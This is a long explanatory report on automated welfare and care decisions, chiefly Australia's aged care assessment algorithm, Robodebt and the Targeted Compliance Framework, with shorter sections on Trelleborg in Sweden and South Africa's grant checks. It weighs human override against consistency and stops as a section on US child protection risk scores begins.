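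People who moved from the old system can find the new classes confusing as well as low. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* comes from someone whose partner has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old scheme and was reassessed at level 3 of eight, which the petitioner calls "a fraction of the support". The couple cannot cover the difference from a pension of $900 a fortnight, so they have to give up the physiotherapy. One family's account cannot show whether the new class was wrong, but it does show that a class can determine whether someone keeps a therapy they need.

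### A second algorithm for the queue

A person with a funding class does not receive the money immediately, because the government releases a limited number of places. A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, and assessors cannot change that result either. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the system, explains that assessors still help draw up the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits that the two algorithms set.

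The priority category can matter more than the class. SocialMag describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. By the time the money arrives, she may be much sicker than when she was assessed. The Rules provide for a reassessment after a significant change in circumstances, but a family then has to start again.

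The Nationals' *Aged care watchdog confirms Labor’s failures hurting older Australians*, a press release from an opposition party, cites evidence to a Senate committee that the algorithm rated only 129 of more than 100,000 people as urgent, or about one in a thousand. An urgent category has to be small to be useful, and the figure alone does not show how many people should have been in it. But a category this small can hardly separate those who can wait three months from those who can wait a year.

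The department answers that funds are limited, a valid point that its critics tend to overlook. If the number of places is fixed, an assessor who moves one person up the queue moves down others she never meets. The petition cites a finding by *Four Corners*, an investigative television programme, that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. Those deaths occurred before assessors lost the override. They are evidence of a shortage, which no change to the algorithm would fix, although a shortage makes it more important to order the queue correctly.

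### How assessors lost the override

Accounts differ about when the government decided to remove the override. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget and took effect on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, assessors had been led to expect that they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, but that ability was removed without consultation or announcement when Support at Home began. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who sat on the working group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

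Both accounts can be true, because the government may have settled the policy in early 2024, written it into the Rules in September 2025 and told assessors only at the end of October. The department's internal papers are consistent with this. On 31 October, the day before the new system started, it issued a revised assessment manual and prepared a script for telephone calls to every assessment organisation. According to the petition, released emails show that the department had warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to overrule the algorithm.

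According to the script, officials were to say that the manual had "clarified" when assessors and delegates may override the algorithm, and then that these circumstances "are now limited". Overrides are allowed for residential care and for short-term help, such as restorative care, care after a hospital stay and end-of-life care. They are not allowed for ongoing help at home, so an assessor must accept a class 5 result. The manual tells assessors not to use the override function to move anyone from class 3 to class 4. A list of prepared answers attached to the script describes the change more frankly, with one question beginning "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

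The override button is still on the screen, and an assessor who presses it must give a reason, as she would for one of the listed exceptions. But from 1 November the department planned to monitor how often assessors used it and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of managing the contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. An assessor who ignores the guidance therefore leaves her employer to explain her decision to the department, its largest customer.

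The obstacle is legal, and new software could not remove it. Delegates make the formal decision under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, which requires them to follow the criteria in the Rules. Those criteria consist of the scores and the compounding factors, with no clause for special circumstances, so delegates have no power to depart from the result. The department told assessment organisations that it was acting on clear legal guidance, and the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors had no authority to substitute a different decision.

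In a prepared answer, the department says that assessors may not override the result for First Nations people. They should instead consider using the culturally appropriate tests in the IAT, which include a cognitive assessment developed for Indigenous people in the Kimberley. The department's general position is that assessors should use professional judgement when completing the assessment, by choosing which of 11 clinically validated tests to use and how to conduct the conversation. The formula then determines the result from their answers.

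That position is worth taking seriously. A skilled assessor can get a proud man to admit that he has fallen twice, which an algorithm cannot do. But if assessors could also change the result, two people who gave the same answers could again get different budgets depending on who visited them. To judge how serious that problem was, we would need to know how often assessors overrode the algorithm when they could, whether they raised or lowered budgets, and whether people's later needs justified the changes. If nearly all overrides raised budgets, for example, removing the power would have saved money as well as made decisions more uniform, and the government should defend the removal on both grounds.

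Independent senator David Pocock objected at the Senate hearing, asking what the point of assessors was if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their written observations. The assessors' role is to supply the algorithm's data. Whether that makes good use of a nurse's or occupational therapist's skills depends on how much of what they notice can be recorded in answers to the assessment questions.

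### What the trial covered

The department often cites a large trial in support of the algorithm. In April 2023 it began a three-month pilot of the IAT, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. It then hired Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, to review the data. The review is among the papers the department released, and it covers much less than readers of the department's statements might expect.

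Taylor Fry gave an opinion on whether the data were fit for purpose, considering whether they were complete, whether the tests measured what they were supposed to and gave stable results, and whether the sample might over-represent people with high or low needs. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the two incontinence scales or the geriatric depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Very few participants took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. Cognition and continence are both among the compounding factors.

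The consultants did not review the model that the department was building from the data. They had in mind a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and they called it prudent to run such systems this way for a period before full implementation. They noted that the department was still working out how to translate recommended services into funding. They considered it important to their opinion that a human might keep the final decision. They wrote that it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove that human.

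Taylor Fry had therefore approved, with reservations, a set of data for building an advisory tool. The consultants expressly declined to say how far a human decision-maker should keep responsibility, which is the question that matters most for assessors. They expected "substantial testing" of the model to come first and its results to inform the answer.

Accounts differ on how much of that testing took place. Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reports that officials conceded at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited the 22,000 live trials of IAT questions and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. These statements do not really conflict, because trialling a questionnaire shows whether assessors can use it and what people answer, not whether the algorithm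 classifies people correctly. Testing that would mean comparing the algorithm's classes with the help that people turned out to need, or at least with the judgement of experienced assessors who had not seen the result.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the same complaint, that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It adds that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This second argument is weaker, because independent errors partly cancel when a program adds up many scores, which is one reason long questionnaires are often more reliable than short ones. Errors are a bigger problem when they all point the same way, as when a person plays down every difficulty, or when bands turn a small error into a large one. The article also warns that the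 algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would. This is possible, but nobody has published the comparison needed to show it.

### Complaints and reviews

Criticism began within months of the launch. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether his reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The phrase alludes to Robodebt, the automated debt scheme. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, drew the same comparison. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

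A person who disagrees with a class can request a review in writing within 28 days of receiving the notice. A delegate who finds a mistake in an assessment has 42 days from the decision to request a correction.

Aged Care Guide gives results for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of those they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59 per cent figure cannot be applied to all classifications, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. The small number of requests also does not prove that the other classifications are right, because many of those affected are frail or have dementia, and they have only 28 days to understand a classification, find help and write to a government department.

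A reviewer is presumably bound by the same Rules as the delegate. If so, she can raise a person's class only by finding that some of the answers were wrong, and the 132 changed decisions are mainly evidence about the quality of the assessments. This would partly support the department, since it would suggest that better interviews could prevent many bad results. But people whose answers are correct and whose class is still plainly too low would have no remedy, because a review would only repeat the calculation.

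### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints might miss the central issue, the algorithm itself.

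Anderson published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The fullest news account, EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), reports that he criticised the lack of an adequate public explanation of how answers lead to results. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

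He said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. A year earlier, one of its officials had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. They meant different things by the term. The equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, unlike a neural network, but the department did not publish them for eleven months, so nobody outside could examine them during that time.

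On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department released information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. Reproduction is the right standard because if a university team can take a set of anonymous answers and arrive at the class the program assigned, a family's adviser can do the same and find out which answer cost the family money. A general description of the method would not allow this.

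In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, Anderson makes his report's strongest criticism, that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created and may still not understand them. He also concludes that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This goes further than a complaint about harshness because it challenges the department's main argument, that the system is consistent.

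The Ombudsman also rejected the department's use of the trials, saying that they and the consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, adds that government information gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, and that there was no meaningful consultation on that model.

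The department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, and had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications the contracts required. These findings bear directly on the argument that assessors contribute their judgement through the answers they enter. Under a binding formula, no later step can correct those answers, so an agency that removes its professionals' control over the result has more reason to check that the people entering the answers are qualified. SocialMag reports that the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

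The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. According to Orange City Life, Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but this must rest on complaints and individual cases, since he had no measured error rate. MND Australia's fear was therefore partly justified. The report makes a strong case that the department could not show that its algorithm worked, but it does not show that the algorithm does not work. Anderson proposed an independent clinical evaluation to fill this gap.

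The first of his ten recommendations to attract attention was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department merely "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and said the government would consider the report. They had also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

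### An override or an escalation route

The government's alternative to an override is the escalation process, in which an assessor who believes a result is wrong would refer it to the department for a decision. The plan took shape over several months. By June, HelloCare had dismissed it as a modest administrative fix. UA.News dates the announcement to July, while SocialMag says the government announced a strengthened review route on 16 October. The government expects the route to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances only.

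An escalation route would protect consistency better than an override, because a small central team would see all the disputed cases and could treat them alike. It would also produce a record of the algorithm's errors, which the department could use to correct the formula for everybody. But the people deciding would not have met the older person, and referral takes time that someone with a fast-moving disease doesn't have. Assessors under pressure to get through a long waiting list may not refer a case unless the error is glaring. The Ombudsman doubted that the route would be enough.

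The route also faces the legal difficulty that led to the override's removal. As long as the Rules tie every ongoing class to the scores, the department's staff, like assessors, cannot put a person in class 5 when the formula gives class 4. Unless the government amends the Rules to let staff depart from the formula, the route can only correct mistaken answers, which the existing review already does.

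The opposition wants to let assessors override the formula again. Anne Ruston, its health spokeswoman in the Senate, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, which would also have to pass it. Ruston argues that technology may support an assessment but must never replace professional judgement. That principle leaves open how to keep overrides from using up a fixed pool of money. A bill could address this by requiring written reasons for overrides and publication of the number and direction of the changes.

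In November 2026 a Senate committee sided with the critics and called in its interim report for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to a short account by Yesil (2026), *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The committee found, he reports, that flawed scoring in the IAT severely delays care, raises costs and pushes older people into hospital.

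The delays probably have several causes. In the *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the whole aged care system, lists flaws in the IAT among the things that speed up people's decline, along with long waits for assessments and services, the design of co-payments, rising prices and too much reliance on hardship applications. An override would help a person whom the formula has classified wrongly, but it would not shorten the wait for an assessment or lower the price of an hour's care. If assessors used it generously without new money, other people would wait longer.

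### Computer-generated budgets for disabled people

The government is planning something similar for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities. Someone would assess a participant's support needs, and computer-guided tools would then generate the budget. Healthed's 2026 article *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is moving towards these tools and that many people fear "robo-planning".

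The word "guided" leaves open how much discretion NDIS planners would keep. If planners may change the generated budget after giving reasons, the tool would set a default, like the one Swedish employment advisers work with. If the law requires the budget to follow from the assessed needs by a fixed method, planners will be unable to change it, as home care assessors are now, regardless of what their software allows. Disabled people's needs also vary more than a scale of eight classes can easily capture. A young man with a spinal injury who wants to work and a woman with a severe intellectual disability who cannot be left alone may need equally expensive support for different reasons, and a formula would need many questions to tell them apart. The government could test the budgets against planners' own decisions before making them binding, as Taylor Fry expected in home care.

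## Decisions made without a caseworker

Home care assessors in Australia cannot change the formula's result, but they do interview the person being assessed. Other agencies let software make a decision, or complete its last step, without a caseworker. Someone must first rewrite the legal rule so that applying it requires no judgement.

Suppose a law lets an agency stop a woman's benefit if she misses an appointment without a reasonable excuse. A caseworker can apply this rule as written, but a programmer has to change it first, because "reasonable excuse" is an open term and a program can only process defined fields. The designers therefore list accepted excuses, such as illness or a funeral, and give each one a code. If a woman stayed away because her violent former husband was waiting outside the office, the program records no reasonable excuse unless the designers included that reason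 in the list.

The word "may" causes a different problem. It allows the caseworker to leave the benefit alone even when there was no good excuse, perhaps because the woman turned up the same afternoon. A program needs an instruction, so "may stop" becomes "if there is no excuse, then stop". In many cases, the excuse field will also be empty. A caseworker would pick up the phone, but the program needs a default. The designers can treat an empty field as no excuse, as a good excuse, or as a reason to send the case to a person. If they choose the harshest of these, the rule becomes:

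if attended = no and excuse = empty, then stop payment

A system's defaults determine who has to prove what. If the system takes an empty field to mean that a recipient has no excuse, she must discover that the agency lacks the information and supply it before her payments stop. The designers could avoid this by sending every doubtful case to a caseworker, but the agency would then save less money. Agencies in Australia, Sweden and South Africa have made these choices quite differently.

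### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who works for only half the year can receive the full benefit for the other half, however much she earned before. Under the Robodebt scheme, Centrelink, which pays the benefits, compared the income that recipients had declared with tax office records. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), written for members of a class action over the scheme, says the action covers letters that Centrelink sent from July 2015 about differences between the two.

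The tax records gave a person's total income for a period that did not always match the weeks they had worked. To get fortnightly figures, the system divided the total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court described the result as "notional as distinct from actual" income.

Averaging can create a debt, as in this example with invented figures. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

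| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,500 | $0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $750 | $750 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as she does not claim | $0 |
| Reduction based on the average | None, as she does not claim | $300 |

She earned $19,500 over the year, which averaging spreads over 26 fortnights at $750 each. The system therefore alleges that Centrelink overpaid her in every fortnight on benefit:

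13 × 0.5 × ($750 − $150) = $3,900

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing. The arithmetic is also correct, and the program would produce the same debt in every test. The error is using a yearly total to assess individual fortnights.

Averaging is unfair to honest people, and it is also a poor way to catch fraud because it can miss real overpayments. If another recipient secretly earned $300 in each of 13 fortnights on benefit and nothing during the rest of the year, his average would be $150, and the system would find no debt, although he owes $975 under the same rule.

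Income averaging works only when earnings are steady. In The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission on Robodebt, points out that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a misleading average, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* describes a more basic fault identified by University of Queensland researchers. The algorithm could not handle different spellings of an employer's name in the two databases. A program that treats two spellings as two employers may count the same wages twice.

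Centrelink had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff had done more to check the facts. According to the Royal Commission's report, republished in part by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers used to talk to recipients, examine their files and use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Robodebt dropped these steps and let the agency act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Unless recipients supplied details that contradicted the figure, the system would automatically raise a debt and, under the scheme's plans, add a 10 per cent penalty.

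In the illustration, the penalty would add $390. To avoid it, the woman would need to realise that the letter was wrong, work out why, and find payslips from an employer she might have left years ago. Robodebt thus treated missing information unfavourably in two ways, by using the average in place of fortnightly earnings and by treating silence as a failure to disprove that average.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Some of these people may have owed money, but a debt based only on averaged income could not establish whether they did, or how much.

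In 2019 the Federal Court found that a debt the scheme had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that a minister had announced a week earlier that the government would raise no more debts from averaging alone. The government later admitted in a class action that such debts had no proper legal basis. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a barristers' summary, reports that the court approved a settlement of A$112 million and declared that decisions relying solely on averaging were invalid, subject to certain circumstances.

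The court set that settlement aside because the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known. In June 2026, the court gave judgment on a new settlement. The judgment's opening summary, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

### What the Royal Commission recommended

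In the preface to the Royal Commission's July 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The commission also concluded that removing "the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. It attributed the harm to more than software, also describing missing or neglected design frameworks and suppressed concerns.

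The commission made two recommendations on automated decisions. One was for the monitoring body that the Ombudsman later cited in his home care report. The other, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, was for legislative reform. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its cautious wording. The commission recommended only that the government "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation.

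Centrelink can flag a recipient's file to show that the person is vulnerable, for example because of an illness, and its system could let the flag expire automatically. The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended removing automatic expiry and requiring staff to speak to the person before deleting a flag. Automatic expiry is convenient, but it treats a lack of recent information as evidence that the person is no longer vulnerable.

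The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, but promised little on automation. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government would consider a legal framework and a statutory agency to audit automated decisions.

### Payment cancellations after the law changed

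Unlike Robodebt, whose method was wrong from the start, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework became unlawful because parliament changed the law and nobody changed the software. The framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who repeatedly fail to do what their benefit requires, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. Private employment services, known as providers, set most of these tasks. Jobseekers collect demerits for failures, and after five demerits and two checks on whether they can manage the tasks, they may enter a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

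Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" impose these penalties if the jobseeker had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment replaced "must" with "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a caseworker at Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, now had to decide whether the excuse was reasonable and, if it was not, whether cancellation was appropriate. The notes accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

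The software had no step for considering the second question. When a caseworker recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the system immediately cancelled the payment. This had correctly implemented the word "must", but it became unlawful overnight, although the code had not changed. The caseworkers did not consider the second question either, so both their procedures and the program were at fault.

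Australian law allows a computer to make social security decisions, which then count as decisions of the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. But the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion that parliament had created. His office's guidance says the courts have not yet settled whether discretion must always be exercised by a person, and it advises agencies not to automate any discretion without independent legal advice.

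The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, so neither group spotted the problem. Later quality checks did not find it either. Such checks can easily miss this kind of error if they only compare the program's results with the agency's own business rules, because both are based on the same outdated reading of the law.

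The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, when the department paused them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 decisions because some people lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The program applied the same cancellation rule to everyone, so this difference probably arose earlier, in how people came to enter the penalty zone. A caseworker who considered each person's circumstances at the last step could have corrected some of it.

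Nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if caseworkers had used their discretion, since some might well have lost them anyway. By December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 people, averaging about $1,440, or roughly four weeks of benefit at the lowest rate. The Ombudsman still found the process unfair because people claiming further losses had to track down old records, even though the agency had made the mistake. Robodebt had also left the people with the fewest means responsible for supplying missing information.

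The system had problems beyond this one clause. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole system and reported in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable. Deloitte could not give assurance that the decisions were sound, and it found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. The department's IT staff had known since April 2020 about an earlier error, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long.

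Parliament had foreseen some of this risk, and the 2022 act that introduced "may" also required the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and accessibility. In 2023 the department paused its draft to wait for a government-wide policy on automation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says in *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* that it consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when it resumed some penalties on 26 October.

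Under the resumed powers, the government can cancel payments when someone fails to reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and can suspend them when someone refuses work. The power over persistent failures, which led to the 964 cancellations, remains paused until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the head of the department, promises human involvement in key parts of the process and discretion where the law requires it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) puts the cost of repairing the system at $44 million, most of it for human decision-makers. Automation had saved money partly by leaving out human decisions that the law required.

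Welfare groups think the restart came too soon. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other organisations object that the department has not shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally, far more than the Ombudsman has established. However, he noted concerns about cancellations for failing to reconnect, which are among the decisions that have now resumed.

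### Social assistance in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people, automated decisions but removed less judgement. It was the first municipality in Sweden to let software decide applications for social assistance, the last-resort payment for people who cannot support themselves. For *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) followed an application through the process and interviewed the politicians, managers and caseworkers involved.

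An applicant logs in with an electronic ID and enters details of her household, income, rent and other expenses. The website then offers her an appointment the next day with a caseworker who specialises in employment. The caseworker checks whether she has looked for work, discusses her skills and needs, and draws up a plan of activities with her. If she is too ill to work or has a drug problem, a caseworker who handles such cases takes over.

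The application then goes to a software robot, a program that operates other programs as a person would, by logging in and copying information between them. It opens the case management system under a caseworker's login, transfers the applicant's details to a spreadsheet, and prepares a check against records from bodies such as the Social Insurance Board. It also checks that the applicant has an active plan. It then calculates the payment and can approve the application in full or in part, or refuse it. The applicant receives a text message and an email and can read the decision online.

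Swedish law requires applicants to do what they can to support themselves, a requirement that is open to interpretation. Trelleborg turned it into a data field, as any automated system must, but the robot only checks whether a plan exists. By then, a person has already met the applicant and judged what she can reasonably do. The designers did not at first require applicants to prove their income or expenses, though the municipality asked about one in ten for documents. From May 2019, new applicants had to attach documents such as a rent contract.

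According to municipal reports, the robot processed 30 per cent of online applications entirely and at least part of 85 per cent. Its share of all applications was smaller, since a quarter of people still applied on paper in 2017. Refusals were much harder to program than approvals. An approval requires every condition to be met, but a refusal can have many grounds, and the municipality has to state and justify the right one. Caseworkers therefore still handled complicated refusals, and they considered all appeals. Help desk staff explained refusals to applicants and told them how to appeal, but would not write the appeal for them.

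The municipality promises decisions within a few days. Caseworkers said they spent less time on routine applications and more on difficult cases and on helping people find work. These gains are plausible, but the robot may not have produced all of them, because Trelleborg introduced online applications and a shorter procedure in 2015, about two years before it added the robot. Trelleborg also reports lower spending on social assistance and more people supporting themselves, but Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not measure how much the new model contributed to either change. Spending could also have fallen because people who needed help stopped applying.

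The researchers drew their evidence largely from the people who ran the system. The researchers interviewed no applicants and did not test whether the decisions were fair or legally correct. The municipality claimed that the robot's decisions were correct because they followed the rules, but a program that followed a mistaken version of the rules could be defended in the same way. The designers built the robot by filming a caseworker at work and programming what they saw, so it could have copied her shortcuts along with her knowledge of the law.

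One manager admitted in 2018 that the municipality needed to be clearer about how the robot made decisions. Some staff resisted their new duties, while others welcomed being able to apply the rules without facing disappointed or threatening applicants. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2019) note in *Robot takeover?*, an earlier workshop draft, that social workers had publicly criticised the model and that it had also drawn criticism in some of the places that adopted it. A town that copies the robot but cuts the meetings with caseworkers would lose the part of the process that deals with open questions.

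### Bank checks in South Africa

South Africa used automation to decide who was poor enough to receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which it introduced in May 2020 and which is now worth R370 a month (about US$23). The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the system in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Applicants could have no income and no other grant, and the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people.

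The grant was digital from the beginning, but regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive. The system checked applicants against government databases and examined their bank accounts. Income had to be defined in a way that a program could apply, and one test was whether the person had received any bank deposit. A woman whose sister lent her money for food, or who collected a neighbour's wages in her account, could therefore appear to have an income.

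A caseworker could have asked what the deposit was for. Instead, the rejected applicant had to appeal online, which was difficult for someone who had already struggled to apply without a phone or a reliable connection. An appeal that relies on similar data will also tend to repeat the original mistake, so the reviewer must be able to accept other evidence, such as a note from the sister, to correct it.

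According to Gaffley, the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rands. He attributes the fall to the new digital process. The fall alone does not show how many rejections were wrong, because the old process may have paid people who did not qualify. But 5.6 million is less than a third of the government's own estimate of the target group, so it is unlikely that the system mainly removed ineligible people.

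The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, went to court in July 2023, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants joined the case. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal, with a hearing set for 25 August 2026. Gaffley concludes from the ruling that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that agencies must monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

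### Which decisions software can make alone

Software is best suited to decisions with fixed criteria, reliable data and a result that favours the service user. The increase in Dutch child benefit when a child turns six meets all these conditions. The law sets the age, the register contains the date of birth, and the agency does not need to hear from parents before paying them more. If the program makes a mistake, the state usually bears the initial cost and can correct the error later without leaving anyone unable to buy food. Parents lose this protection if the agency later treats its overpayment as their debt and demands it back with a penalty.

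Fixed criteria alone do not make a decision suitable for automation. The income rule behind Robodebt was precise and easy to program, but the agency did not have the fortnightly earnings data that the formula required. In South Africa, the bank records may have been accurate about deposits but still poor evidence of income. Before automating a decision, an agency therefore has to check that its data are both accurate and sufficient to establish the facts the law requires.

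Some decisions that take money away can also be automated. If a benefit ends on a fixed birthday, a caseworker has nothing to decide, and a letter sent some weeks before gives the person time to point out a wrong date. But when the law uses the word "may", or the evidence is incomplete, the program should stop and pass the case to someone who can ask questions and reach a different decision. Trelleborg came close to this arrangement by letting the robot approve straightforward applications and leaving complicated refusals to staff.

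People whose cases do not fit the program will wait longer than others, and they may need the money just as badly. An agency could reduce this problem by making provisional payments until a caseworker reviews their cases. It would lose some money to people who turn out not to qualify, but it would not leave people with nothing because a field was empty.

Defenders of automation can reply that staff also misapply rules, and the Australian record gives them good evidence. For decades Centrelink used income apportionment, which spread wages from one pay period across the benefit fortnights it overlapped. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) traces the method to an internal policy and reports unlawful debts of $4.31 billion affecting almost three million people. That is more than twice the sum claimed under Robodebt, but the comparison makes apportionment look worse than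 it was, since the median debt was only $330 and a lawful recalculation may leave many people owing a similar amount. Still, the case shows that an official instruction can spread a legal error through an agency as widely as a program can.

Providers in the Targeted Compliance Framework also made many mistakes. The Ombudsman found that other officials overturned a high proportion of their decisions. Services Australia, for example, concluded that large numbers of jobseekers had never been able to meet the plans their providers had set. A program that applied clear rules to good data might have treated these people more consistently.

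But staff at Services Australia discovered that the plans were unrealistic when they assessed the jobseekers themselves. A program that relied on the providers' records would have counted the missed appointments correctly and penalised people for failing at tasks they could not do. Agencies can automate the counting to reduce human error, but they still need someone to check the providers' records before a payment stops.

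## Risk scores that workers may reject in child protection

Some child protection agencies in the United States give caseworkers a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Caseworkers may reject the score, unlike Australia's home care formula, which assessors cannot change. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) explains that American agencies receive about four million such calls a year and cannot visit every family. In California, most children whose maltreatment an agency first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Agencies also visit many families without finding abuse or neglect. According to the online magazine Defector, New York City left almost 80 per cent of its cases unsubstantiated in 2023.

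### From a telephone call to a score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county invited bids in 2014, chose a team from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, and launched the tool in August 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the original version worked.

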